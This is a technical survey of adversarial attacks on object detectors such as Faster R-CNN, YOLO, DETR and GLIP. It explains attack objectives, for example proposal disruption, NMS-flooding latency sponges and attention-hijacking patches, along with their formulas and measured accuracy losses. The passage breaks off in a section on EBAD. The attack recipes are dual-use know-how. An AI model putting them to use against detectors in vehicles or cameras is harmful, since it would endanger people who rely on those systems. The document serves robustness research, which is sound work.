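# Adversarial robustness of object detectors: DETR and GLIP compared with two-stage and one-stage designs

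## The detector designs and how an attack on them works

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, around the objects it finds, each with a class label such as "car" and a confidence score. Autonomous vehicles, surveillance cameras and robots depend on these lists. Researchers mostly evaluate detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with annotated boxes for 80 classes. It has about 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images, with an average of seven objects per image. An older collection, PASCAL VOC, has 20 classes.

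An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, often by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers first found such images for classifiers, which give each image one label, so an attack either works or fails. A detector can go wrong in more ways. It can miss a pedestrian, report a car on an empty road, label a bus as a truck, or put the right label on a badly placed box.

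An attacker who knows the model can bring the accuracy of the convolutional detectors of the 2010s close to zero. Two other families have appeared since 2020. Detection transformers began with DETR, and vision-language detectors such as GLIP and Grounding DINO take the names of the objects to find as text. The best of these score well above the older designs on clean images. It is harder to establish whether they also lose less accuracy under attack, partly because they differ from the older designs in several ways at once.

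### One photograph through four designs

Almost every detector consists of a backbone and a head. The backbone is a general image network, usually pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, that turns pixels into a grid of feature vectors. The head turns those features into boxes and classes. According to Li, Chen and Hu (2023) in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, backbones and heads have evolved in parallel and mostly independently, so a designer can combine them fairly freely.

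A street photograph, 800 pixels high and 1,056 wide, shows a woman, her bicycle and a parked car. ResNet-50, a convolutional backbone common in these comparisons, reduces the height and width by a factor of 32, producing a grid of 25 by 33 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. Many detectors also use finer grids, which help with small objects. The four designs differ in how they process the backbone's output.

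Faster R-CNN is the standard two-stage detector. Its first stage, the region proposal network, places template boxes called anchors, in several shapes and sizes, at every grid position. The network scores each anchor on whether it contains an object of any kind, and moves and resizes it to fit the object better. The highest-scoring boxes become proposals. The second stage uses the features inside each proposal to assign a class and adjust the box again.

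By now perhaps a dozen overlapping boxes cover the parked car. The last step, non-maximum suppression (NMS), keeps the box with the highest confidence score in a class and deletes the others in that class that overlap it too much. NMS measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

A one-stage detector predicts class scores and box coordinates in one dense pass, without proposals. Nine anchors at each of the 825 grid positions would yield 7,425 candidate boxes, nearly all of them covering background. Many one-stage detectors therefore train with the focal loss, a form of cross-entropy that reduces the contribution of easy cases. SSD, RetinaNet and YOLOv3 use anchors, while FCOS and YOLOX predict the box directly from each grid point. All of them need NMS because their training rules let several anchors or points count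 as correct for the same object.

DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), changes that training rule. It keeps the ResNet backbone and replaces everything after it with a transformer. The 825 feature vectors, each reduced to 256 numbers, first pass through an encoder. Its layers use attention, which turns each vector into a weighted average of all the vectors, with weights that depend on how well they match. Information can therefore travel between any two parts of the photograph in a single layer. A decoder then takes 100 learned vectors, called object queries, which attend to one another and to the encoded image. Each query produces exactly one output, either a class with a box or the label "no object".

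The photograph has three objects and the decoder gives 100 outputs, so training has to settle which output answers for which object. DETR pads the list of true objects with "no object" entries up to 100 and searches for the assignment $\sigma$ with the lowest total cost:

$$\hat\sigma=\arg\min_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(y_i,\hat y_{\sigma(i)}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}=-\hat p_{\sigma(i)}(c_i)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{box}}(b_i,\hat b_{\sigma(i)})$$

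Here $c_i$ and $b_i$ are the class and box of true object $i$, $\hat p$ is the predicted probability of that class, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{box}}$ combines coordinate distance with an overlap term. The cost is constant for "no object" entries. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment efficiently. Three queries receive the woman, the bicycle and the car as their training targets. The other 97 receive "no object", at a tenth of the normal weight so that they do not dominate the loss. If two queries place a box on the car, only one can be matched to it, and the loss penalises the other. Over training, the queries learn to suppress duplicates through the attention between them.

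Carion and colleagues tested whether DETR needs non-maximum suppression (NMS) by adding it. NMS improved accuracy after the first decoder layer, where queries cannot yet influence one another, but slightly lowered it after the last layers because it deleted correct boxes.

*A Survey of Visual Transformers* (2021) lists the instability of one-to-one matching among DETR's problems and names two successors that address it. DN-DETR adds a denoising task to training, and DINO builds on DN-DETR with extra negative examples labeled "no object", which reduces redundant boxes.

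GLIP changes the classifier at the end of the head. In an ordinary detector the class scores are a matrix product, $S_{\text{cls}}=OW^\top$, where the rows of $O$ are the feature vectors of the candidate regions and the rows of $W$ are learned vectors, one for each class. The list of classes is fixed once training ends. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training*, replaced $W$ with the output $P$ of a language model:

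$$S_{\text{ground}}=OP^\top$$

GLIP takes a text prompt such as "person. bicycle. car.", which the language model BERT turns into one vector for each word or word fragment. GLIP scores a region for "car" by taking the dot product of the region's vector and the vector for that word. When a name splits into fragments, as "toothbrush" does, GLIP averages their probabilities. To find prams in the street photograph, the user can add "pram" to the prompt without retraining the model.

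Image and text also mix before that final product, in the last layers of the two encoders, where the region vectors and word vectors attend to each other. Li, Zhang and colleagues call this step deep fusion. Because of it, an attack that changes the pixels changes the word vectors as well as the region vectors, whereas in a detector that joins image and text only at the end, it would change only the region vectors.

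Grounding DINO reaches a similar result by extending DINO, a transformer detector. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026) describes its parts. An image encoder and a BERT text encoder feed a module that blends their features. The text then guides the selection of queries, and a decoder refines those queries by attending to both the image and the text. A contrastive loss ties each predicted object to its words, and the box loss uses coordinate distance and overlap, as in DETR.

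### What changed along with the head

Detectors described as "modern" can differ from older ones in at least four ways: the head, the backbone, the amount of training data and the size of the model. These vary separately, so the detectors can't be placed on a single scale from old to modern to look for a trend in robustness. The original DETR has a transformer head on a convolutional backbone. GLIP combines a transformer backbone, Swin, with Dynamic Head, a detection head from outside the DETR family, trained here with the focal loss of one-stage detectors. RTMDet and YOLOX are recent but fully convolutional. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) includes a Mask R-CNN, a close relative of Faster R-CNN, on a Swin backbone.

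The table lists the detector versions that recur in robustness tests and the year each detector first appeared. The last column excludes the ImageNet images used to pretrain most backbones.

| Detector | Year | Backbone in the tests | Head | Box or caption data beyond the benchmark's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 2015 | ResNet-50 | two-stage | none |
| SSD | 2015 | VGG-16 | one-stage, anchors | none |
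| RetinaNet | 2017 | ResNet-50 | one-stage, anchors | none |
| Mask R-CNN | 2017 | Swin-T | two-stage | none |
| YOLOv3 | 2018 | Darknet-53 | one-stage, anchors | none |
| FCOS | 2019 | ResNet-50 | one-stage, no anchors | none |
| DETR | 2020 | ResNet-50 | queries, no NMS | none |
| YOLOX | 2021 | CSPNet (convolutional) | one-stage, no anchors | none |
| GLIP | 2021 | Swin-T or Swin-L | Dynamic Head, scored against text | 0.66 to 2.66 million images with boxes; up to 0.8 million human-annotated grounding examples and 24 million captions |
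| DN-DETR | 2022 | ResNet-50 | queries, no NMS | none |
| DINO | 2022 | Swin-L | queries, no NMS | none |
| RTMDet | 2022 | CSPNeXt (convolutional) | one-stage, no anchors | none |
| Grounding DINO | 2023 | Swin-T or Swin-B | queries selected by text | large image-text collections |

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran comparisons that show how much each ingredient contributes to clean accuracy. Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 scores 40.2 on COCO's main accuracy measure. With no language model or extra detection data, Dynamic Head scores 49.7 on a small Swin backbone and 58.4 on a large one. Further pretraining data brings the large version to 60.3. The large GLIP reaches 60.8 on the same validation images, and a variant with more COCO-related pretraining data set a record of 61.5 on the held-out test set when it appeared. Language therefore accounts for very few of the roughly 20 points between Faster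 R-CNN and GLIP. If GLIP also loses less accuracy under some attack, the text prompt is only one possible explanation, and these figures don't make it the obvious one.

DETR and Faster R-CNN can be compared more fairly. Carion and colleagues gave both a ResNet-50 and about 41 million parameters. They also strengthened Faster R-CNN with DETR's cropping and overlap loss and a longer training schedule of 109 passes over the data, though DETR trained for 500. Both scored 42.0 overall, but DETR was better on large objects (61.1 against 53.4) and worse on small ones (20.5 against 26.6), so an attack that impairs detection of small objects most would affect the two detectors differently.

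### Maximising the detection loss

Training adjusts a detector's weights to lower its loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it. For an image $x$ with $K$ labelled objects, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_d(x+\delta),\qquad \mathcal{L}_d=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\ell_{\text{cls}}(\hat y_i,y_i)+\ell_{\text{reg}}(\hat b_i,b_i)\Big]$$

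The first term measures the error in the class and the second the error in the box. Some detectors add a term for objectness, the score for whether a box contains any object. The constraint $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget, means that no colour value of any pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, which papers give on the scale of 0 to 255.

No formula yields the best $\delta$ directly, so attackers approach it in small steps. The usual procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs here:

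$$\delta_{t+1}=\text{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta_t+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_t}\mathcal{L}_d)\big)$$

At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, keeps only its sign, moves each pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction, and cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. With a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel that starts at 120 must stay between 112 and 128. If its gradient stays positive, the pixel reaches 128 after four steps and stays there while other pixels continue to change.

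The step size $\alpha$ can greatly change the measured robustness of a detector. When $\alpha$ equals the whole budget, a perturbation that starts from zero can only be minus 8, 0 or plus 8 at each pixel. Li, Chen and Hu found that earlier work on defended detectors had used this setting, and they instead used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. The designers of one defended SSD had reported 41.5 AP50 (an accuracy score out of 100, defined below) under an attack on the classification loss. When Li, Chen and Hu changed only the step size, the score fell to 0.7. A claim that a detector resists PGD therefore means little without the number and size of the steps.

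The same method applies to all four designs because they all train on a differentiable loss, but the gradient takes a different path through each. In Faster R-CNN, it can pass through the proposal network as well as the final classifier. In DETR, it passes through the matched pairs. Raising the loss pulls the three matched queries away from the woman, the bicycle and the car, and pushes the 97 unmatched queries towards predicting objects that are not there. In GLIP, the gradient passes through the region-word scores. Plain PGD uses the training loss, which is computed before NMS, so its gradient does not pass through NMS. Attacks on NMS, proposals or attention maps need their own objectives.

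### Outcomes, access and budgets

Attackers can also choose which kind of error the detector makes. In a vanishing attack, they lower the scores of true objects until the detector discards their boxes. In a fabrication attack, they raise the scores of background boxes, sometimes so many that the detector slows down. In a mislabelling attack, they keep the box but change its class, often to one they have chosen; in that case, they optimise a loss that moves the prediction towards that label as well as away from the true one. Maximising the full detection loss instead produces an arbitrary mixture of errors.

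The measured loss of accuracy depends a good deal on the outcome the attack aims for. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, ran three versions of an attack called TOG on YOLOv3 with the same budget and ten steps each. The version without a particular aim removed roughly 60 percent of the detector's accuracy, the vanishing version 39 percent and the fabrication version 27 percent. All three had full access to the same detector, so these gaps don't reflect differences in robustness.

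To separate such effects, Winter and colleagues report two further measures. The first is average precision with all classes merged into one, which reflects only whether the detector found the objects. The second is the share of true objects that the detector both found and labelled correctly. Under EBAD, a mislabelling attack, YOLOv3's score fell by 19.5 percent on the first measure and 51.0 percent on the second.

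The attacker's knowledge matters at least as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients exactly. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks both, computes the perturbation on another detector, the surrogate, and tries the finished image on the victim. Some transfer attacks use several surrogates and maximise a weighted sum of their losses, in the hope that an image that fools all of them will also fool an unfamiliar detector. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the victim. EBAD, for instance, can repeatedly query a victim for the value of its loss and refine the image accordingly.

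A successful attack proves that a detector is vulnerable, whether the attack is white-box or transferred from another model. A failed attack does not prove that the detector is robust, because a different attacker, or one with more access, might succeed. If a perturbation made on Faster R-CNN barely affects DINO, DINO may be hard to fool or may merely have different weak points from Faster R-CNN, and the result is consistent with both. A failed white-box attack is better evidence of robustness than a failed transfer attack, provided that the attacker optimised it well.

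Budgets vary between studies. Li, Chen and Hu allow a change of 8 on PASCAL VOC and 4 on COCO; Nguyen and colleagues allow 10. These changes are small, but their direction makes them harmful. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, random noise of size 10 reduced Faster R-CNN's accuracy on COCO by 5.85 percent, while ten steps of TOG at the same budget reduced it by 55.59 percent.

The meaning of $\epsilon$ varies between papers. Winter and colleagues found that for EBAD it is a strict limit on the final image, while for an attack called CAA it limits only each step, and the total change can exceed it. A third attack, OSFD, run with $\epsilon=5$, produced changes of up to 7. The largest change in any pixel also does not predict what a person would notice. OSFD had the smallest such change in their benchmark, yet it scored 0.19 on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference based on the internal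 features of a neural network, while EBAD with $\epsilon=10$ scored 0.11. They observed informally that changes scoring below 0.2 are hard to see and those above 0.3 leave visible artefacts. Comparing attacks "at equal $\epsilon$" may therefore compare different amounts of damage to the picture. The problem is smaller when comparing detectors under one fixed attack, since every detector then faces the same kind of image.

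### Measuring the damage

A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true box reaches a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence cut-off usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off in one number for each class, and the benchmark then averages AP over classes.

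AP50 sets the IoU threshold at 0.5, so a loosely drawn box can still count as correct. COCO's main measure, mAP, averages the result over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher. A perturbation that shifts every box slightly to one side may therefore lower mAP while leaving AP50 almost unchanged.

Many papers confusingly write "mAP" when they mean AP50. Nguyen and colleagues list Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 at an "mAP" of 58.1 on clean COCO images. Carion and colleagues report about 40 for comparable models when averaging over ten thresholds and about 61 at the single threshold of 0.5, so 58.1 is evidently an AP50. Winter and colleagues also use a threshold of 0.5 for the figures they call mAP.

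Since detectors start from different clean scores, studies often report the relative drop:

$$\text{relative drop}=\Big(1-\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}\Big)\times 100\%$$

Ten steps of the TOG attack reduced Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 58.1 to 25.8, a drop of 32.3 points, or 55.6 percent.

The relative drop measures how much of a detector's accuracy an attack destroys, while the remaining accuracy measures how well the detector still works. The two can rank the same detectors in opposite orders. For example, if detector A scores 60 AP50 on clean images and 30 under attack, and detector B scores 40 and 24, then A has lost 50 percent of its score and B has lost 40 percent. B looks more robust by relative drop, but A would be the better choice for attacked images because it still scores higher on them.

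Modern detectors tend to start from higher clean scores, as A does here, so they can keep more accuracy under attack than an older design even when they lose the same share. Another measure, effective robustness, compares each detector's accuracy under attack with the accuracy predicted from its clean score. The relative drop stops being informative when accuracy under attack is near zero, because a detector that falls from 60 to 1 (a 98.3 percent loss) is as useless in practice as one that falls from 40 to 0.2 (a 99.5 percent loss).

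## Attacks on the parts that only some designs have

Plain PGD works on all four designs, but other attacks target one component: the region proposal network of two-stage detectors, the NMS step of most convolutional detectors, or the attention layers and decoder of DETR. A detector without that component is immune to that exact attack but may fail in the same way through another part. Comparing designs therefore requires checking whether removing the component eliminates the weakness or shifts it elsewhere in the detector.

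### Region proposals

The second stage of Faster R-CNN can't classify an object that no proposal covers. Li, Tian and colleagues exploited this bottleneck in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (2018) with R-AP, an attack that disrupts the proposals. Most two-stage detectors use one of a few standard proposal networks, so the researchers expected the attack to work even on detectors whose details the attacker doesn't know.

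R-AP first selects the proposals worth attacking, namely those with a confidence above 0.4 and an IoU above 0.1 with some true object. It then minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{label}}=\sum_j z_j\log s_j,\qquad L_{\text{shape}}=\sum_j z_j\sum_{k\in\{x,y,w,h\}}(\Delta k_j-\tau_k)^2$$

Here $s_j$ is the confidence of proposal $j$, $z_j$ is 1 for selected proposals and 0 for the rest, and $\Delta k_j$ are the network's corrections to the position and size of the box. The label loss lowers the confidence. The shape loss pulls the corrections towards $\tau_k$, which the attackers set to an unrealistically large 100,000, so any remaining proposal ends up in the wrong place with the wrong shape. The attack runs for up to 210 steps and stops early if no selected proposals are left or the image becomes too degraded.

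On 3,000 COCO images, R-AP reduced the AP50 of Faster R-CNN from 59.2 to 5.1 with a VGG-16 backbone and from 59.5 to 10.5 with ResNet-50. Random noise reduced it by less than one point. R-AP attacked each detector's own proposal network in these tests, and it was much less effective on other detectors. A perturbation computed on the ResNet-101 version reduced that version's AP50 from 63.5 to 16.8, but one computed on the ResNet-50 version reduced it only to 52.8, although both use the same kind of proposal network. R-FCN, a two-stage detector that the attackers treated as unknown, still scored 47.0 (down from 60.1) when they combined perturbations from five networks. The weakness seems to lie more in the learned features that the proposal network uses than in the proposal mechanism itself, because otherwise changing the backbone should have mattered less.

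In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) design camouflage patterns with an objective very similar to R-AP's. Their loss pushes proposal scores towards "background" and the boxes towards a preset distortion. It weights the box term by each proposal's confidence, whereas R-AP uses a fixed threshold.

One-stage detectors and DETR have no proposal stage, but they still have to separate objects from background. An attacker can therefore lower their object scores directly, as the vanishing version of TOG did with YOLOv3. Two-stage detectors may still be more vulnerable because the second stage can't recover an object lost at the first. Li, Tian and colleagues ran R-AP only on models with proposals, so their figures can't show how much this adds to the vulnerability.

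### Non-maximum suppression

Because NMS deletes only overlapping boxes, it leaves alone any number of boxes that are too small to overlap. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, turned this into an attack with the following loss, averaged over all boxes $i$ in the classes under attack:

$$f=\mathbb{E}_i\left[\left(b^0_i\max(p_i)-1\right)^2+\left(\frac{b^w_i\,b^h_i}{W H}\right)^2\right]$$

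The first term pushes each box's confidence (objectness $b^0_i$ times its highest class probability) towards 1, so that the box passes the confidence filter. The second shrinks the box's area as a share of the image. Wang, Li and colleagues also tried to minimise the overlaps directly, which required comparing pairs among the 10,647 boxes YOLOv3 produces. This took 2,376 seconds per image, compared with 1,337 for the version that uses box area, and succeeded less often.

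In attacks on YOLOv3, at least 90 percent of the boxes left after NMS were false even at the weakest setting, and up to 99.9 percent were false at stronger ones. Average precision fell from between 45 and 59 to between 0 and 17.8. The sample was small, with ten COCO images at each strength and 100 images at two of them. Changing the NMS threshold barely helped. Soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes without deleting them, also failed on the one image tested. A perturbation computed on YOLOv3, RetinaNet and SSD together broke NMS in all three.

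While Daedalus ruins the list of detections, *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) uses the same weakness in NMS to slow the detector down. When $n$ candidate boxes don't overlap, NMS keeps the top one, compares it with the other $n-1$, deletes none of them, and repeats with the next. The paper calls the complexity factorial, but NMS makes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is quadratic. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models the running time as constant up to some number of boxes and quadratic beyond it.

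The Phantom Sponges attack adds one fixed pattern to every frame, so an attacker can apply it to live video without computing anything new. Its loss has one term that raises the confidence of candidates below the cut-off, another that shrinks their boxes, and a third that preserves detection of the real objects so that the attack is harder to notice. On clean street images, a small YOLOv5 passed about 80 candidates to NMS. One version of the pattern raised this to 9,000, and the detector still found 77 percent of the original objects. A stronger version, trained without the preserving term, raised it to 19,200, but the detector found only 18 percent of the objects.

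In the worst case, NMS makes about 184 million comparisons for 19,200 boxes, against 3,160 for 80 boxes. Measured NMS time grew far less, from 2.2 to 37.1 milliseconds, presumably because a graphics processor makes many comparisons in parallel. On video, the total time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16. The pattern computed on YOLOv5 left YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 with ten candidates or fewer and did not slow them, but a pattern trained on all three detectors slowed all three.

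Detectors that use NMS differ in how much an attacker can slow them down. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran a related attack, Overload, on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and vehicles. In one software configuration, the running time of YOLOv5s rose from 19.2 to 87.7 milliseconds, while that of YOLOv8s, which also uses NMS, rose only from 18.2 to 21.7. They then trained YOLOv5s on attacked images, which lowered its clean accuracy by about four points. The defended detector took 20.0 milliseconds on clean images and 19.9 under attack, so a designer can largely remove this weakness while keeping NMS.

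DETR's design removes this weakness. It has no NMS and always produces 100 outputs, so its computation depends on the size of the image and not on how many objects appear in it. Wang, Wang and colleagues checked this by tiling single-object images into grids of up to 100 objects. The running times of DETR and of RT-DETR, a faster successor, stayed roughly constant. They tested only clean images, so the argument from the architecture is stronger evidence here than the measurement.

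DETR's protection comes from a cap on its output, which also prevents it from reporting more than 100 real objects. An engineer could get a similar guarantee by capping the number of boxes that enter NMS, but Wang, Wang and colleagues object that a low cap discards real objects in crowded scenes and a high one still lets phantom boxes through. DETR's designers face the same tradeoff when they choose the number of queries. An attacker can also still try to make all 100 queries report objects that aren't there, which would make the output useless even though it arrives on time.

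Detection transformers are not necessarily safe from latency attacks. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) cites attacks on video language models and on the software that serves language models, neither of which relies on NMS. If a detection transformer's computation varied with the image, for example because it skipped low-scoring regions to save time, an attacker could try to increase that computation.

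### Attention

In DETR's encoder, every position of the backbone's feature grid becomes a token, and each token yields three vectors. Its query is compared with the keys of all tokens, and the results decide how much of each token's value it takes in:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=AV,\qquad A=\text{softmax}(B),\qquad B=\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

These encoder queries are separate from the 100 object queries in the decoder. The softmax exponentiates the match scores in $B$ before normalising them, so one high score can take nearly all of a query's attention. If all 825 keys of the street photograph score 0 for some query, each gets 0.12 percent of that query's attention. If one key's score is then raised to 10, that key gets 96 percent. An attacker who makes one key match most of the queries can therefore dominate the whole encoder layer with a single token.

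Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain why a single key can match most queries at once. In trained transformers, queries and keys often form two well-separated clusters, so moving a key towards the query cluster improves its match with all the queries. In a simulation with random inputs, the required change became smaller as the weights grew, as the vectors got longer and as the average input moved away from zero. In DETR encoders, training raises the largest stretching factor of the combined query and key matrices, a measure of weight size, from about 1.3 to between about 8 and 50, depending on the layer.

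Ordinary PGD mostly fails to exploit this weakness. The gradient of $AV$ has one part that runs through the values $V$ and another that runs through the attention weights $A$. When the softmax puts nearly all its weight on a few keys, small changes in the scores barely change the attention weights, so the second part is tiny. Lovisotto and colleagues found that it was typically about a twentieth of the first part in DETR's inner layers and closer to a fifth in the first layer. PGD therefore changes what the tokens contain, almost as if the attention weights were constant.

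Their attack, Attention-Fool, avoids the problem with a loss on the scores before the softmax:

$$L_{kq}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}B_{j\,i^*}$$

Here $i^*$ is the token under the patch, and the sum runs over all $n$ queries. Maximising this term raises the average match between the queries and that token's key. For DETR they applied it only to the first encoder layer, where the features arrive from the convolutional backbone, and took the largest value over the attention heads. They added this to an ordinary classification loss that pushes every prediction towards "background", so that objects go undetected.

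Lovisotto and colleagues tested a patch of 64 by 64 pixels near the top left corner, covering less than 0.64 percent of the image, with 1,000 PGD steps. They excluded predicted and true boxes that lay mostly under the patch, so the loss of accuracy comes from objects elsewhere in the image. The clean scores are higher than DETR's usual score of about 42 because they come from only 100 COCO images. In the table of mAP scores, the last column gives the result when they kept the attention patch but replaced the targeted token with its version from the clean image.

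| DETR backbone | Clean | Patch, ordinary loss | Patch, attention loss added | Attention patch, token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 51.9 |
| ResNet-50, dilated | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 52.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 48.9 |
| ResNet-101, dilated | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 | 56.6 |

Restoring one token out of at least 625 brings back nearly all the lost accuracy, which is unusually direct evidence that the damage passes through the targeted token. The same repair does little against the patch made with the ordinary loss, where ResNet-50 recovers only to 39.0 and ResNet-101 to 33.4. A defence that stopped any single key from dominating the encoder would therefore block Attention-Fool but leave most of the ordinary patch's damage.

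The results for the two backbones are hard to reconcile. Under the ordinary loss, the undilated ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 versions are within about three points of each other, but adding the attention loss leaves ResNet-50 at 21.0 and ResNet-101 at 2.1. Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but dilation complicates that. It doubles the resolution of the feature grid with little effect on model size, and it makes ResNet-50 much more vulnerable (from 21.0 to 7.3) and ResNet-101 slightly less so (from 2.1 to 4.2). With a 48-by-48-pixel patch, the attention loss alone does no better than the ordinary loss against the undilated ResNet-50.

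All four models use the same attention mechanism, so it alone can't explain these gaps. The learned weights or the backbone's activations may matter more than the architecture. The attack may also have optimised less well on ResNet-50, in which case the 21.0 overstates that model's robustness.

### The decoder's intermediate losses

DETR's decoder refines its object queries over several layers. DETR computes a loss after each layer during training but uses only the last layer's predictions at test time. Anyone with the weights can still compute the earlier layers' losses, and Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) based an attack on them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*.

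The attack starts with a single step along the gradient of the classification loss, summed over the final output and the decoder layers, which gives a slightly altered image $x'$. It then runs up to 200 steps of a modified Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, a method that trades off the size of the change against its effect without fixing a budget in advance. The total to be minimised is

$$\omega_1\|x_{\text{adv}}-x'\|_2^2+\omega_2\,c\,f(x_{\text{adv}})-\omega_3\sum_k J^k_{\text{box}}-\omega_4\sum_k J^k_{\text{IoU}}$$

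where $f$ falls to zero once a wrong class outscores the right one, $c$ sets its importance, and the two $J$ terms are the errors in box coordinates and overlap. The sums over $k$ again include the final output and the decoder layers. Because each layer passes its queries to the next, an error forced into an early layer can carry through to the final boxes.

On COCO's 5,000 validation images, the attack reduced the mAP of DETR with ResNet-50 from 42.0 to 8.4, and of the dilated ResNet-101 version from 44.9 to 3.4. PGD at its stronger setting reduced them to 7.0 and 6.3, so the special attack was more effective than PGD on the ResNet-101 version but less effective on the ResNet-50 version. On KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, the special attack reduced the mAP of the four DETR versions to between 6.1 and 7.5, while PGD reduced it to between 2.3 and 3.4.

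Nazeri and colleagues use sample images to argue that their attack achieves its COCO results with less visible changes. However, they limited PGD to a change of 10 per pixel and gave their own attack no such limit. Their size penalty is also measured from $x'$ rather than from the original image, so the first step is not penalized. They didn't test the attack without the intermediate losses, so it is unclear how much those losses contribute.

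The attack transfers poorly to Faster R-CNN, which is the best evidence that it exploits something particular to DETR. Images made on DETR with ResNet-50 lowered the scores of other DETR versions by 87 to 99.5 percent as many points as the original's, but they lowered Faster R-CNN's by only 43.5 percent as many, or about 15 points against 34. For an ordinary C&W attack made on the same DETR, the Faster R-CNN figure was 66.7 percent. But deleting the intermediate losses from a released model would hinder an attacker very little, because the ordinary attack uses only the final class predictions and already takes DETR below 10 mAP at its strongest setting.

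### Receptive fields and global attention

There are two opposite arguments about how attention affects robustness. One is that convolutional detectors are safer because each of their features depends mainly on nearby pixels, an area called the receptive field. A patch in the corner of a photograph should then have little effect on the detection of a car on the other side, whereas in DETR it can affect every token within one layer. The other is that access to the whole scene protects DETR, since intact regions can make up for a damaged one. Lovisotto and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers that attributes transformers' robustness to such global features.

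Their own classifier tests give the receptive-field argument some support. They placed a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the corner or the centre of ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.6 percent on clean images to 49.0 percent with the patch in the corner and 31.1 percent with it in the centre. Distance from the centre therefore reduced the damage, but even the corner patch lowered accuracy by more than 31 points. Position made almost no difference to ViT-B, a transformer classifier, which fell to 0.1 and 0.2 percent under the strongest attack.

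This argument is harder to apply to detectors. A remote patch cut DETR to 2.1 mAP in Lovisotto and colleagues' test, but they did not run the test on Faster R-CNN, so the result doesn't show that a two-stage detector would have withstood the patch. A small receptive field also offers no protection from a perturbation that covers the whole image, because the pixels of every object are then altered. R-AP, which uses such a perturbation, cut Faster R-CNN to 5.1 AP50. At most, the argument applies to patches some distance from the objects they are meant to hide.

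Part of the apparent protection from global attention came from testing with weak attacks. ViT-B at the larger of two image sizes kept 31.2 percent accuracy under a patch optimised with plain PGD. Adding momentum to the optimiser reduced accuracy to 13.2 percent, and a version of the attention loss reduced it to 1.9 percent.

Nazeri and colleagues conclude from DETR's loss of accuracy under whole-image attacks that attention does not provide sufficient protection. They also show attention maps for a sample image, in which the highlighted regions shrink under attack. The maps alone can't establish whether the attention failed first or changed along with everything else, a question Lovisotto and colleagues settled for their patch by replacing tokens. The accuracy figures are enough to show that attention doesn't make DETR safe. But Nazeri and colleagues computed no attack on Faster R-CNN itself,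 so the figures don't rule out that DETR loses somewhat less accuracy than a convolutional detector of similar size and initial accuracy.

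## White-box attacks on detectors trained without a defence

Two white-box tests of DETR seem to contradict each other. When Nguyen and colleagues ran EBAD on DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone, the detector lost 8.0 percent of its AP50. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues ran AFOG on DETR with the same backbone, and the detector's mAP fell from 42.1 to 4.1, a loss of 90 percent. Both attacks had full access to the detector and took at most ten steps. AFOG had the smaller perturbation budget, about 8 compared with 10 for EBAD.

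AP50 is less strict than mAP, and the two tests used different sets of COCO images, but neither difference could plausibly explain the gap between 8 and 90 percent. The two attacks have different objectives, and one is much more effective at achieving its objective. Other gradient attacks on DETR and related detectors help show which result better reflects DETR's robustness.

### EBAD and the small drops

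EBAD's designers built it for an attacker who does not have the victim's weights. The attacker collects $M$ surrogate detectors with weights $\Theta_m$ and picks a wrong label $y'$. Nguyen and colleagues describe the joint loss that attacks of this type minimise, which for a wrong target label becomes

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\,L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\,y';\,\Theta_m),\qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m=1$$

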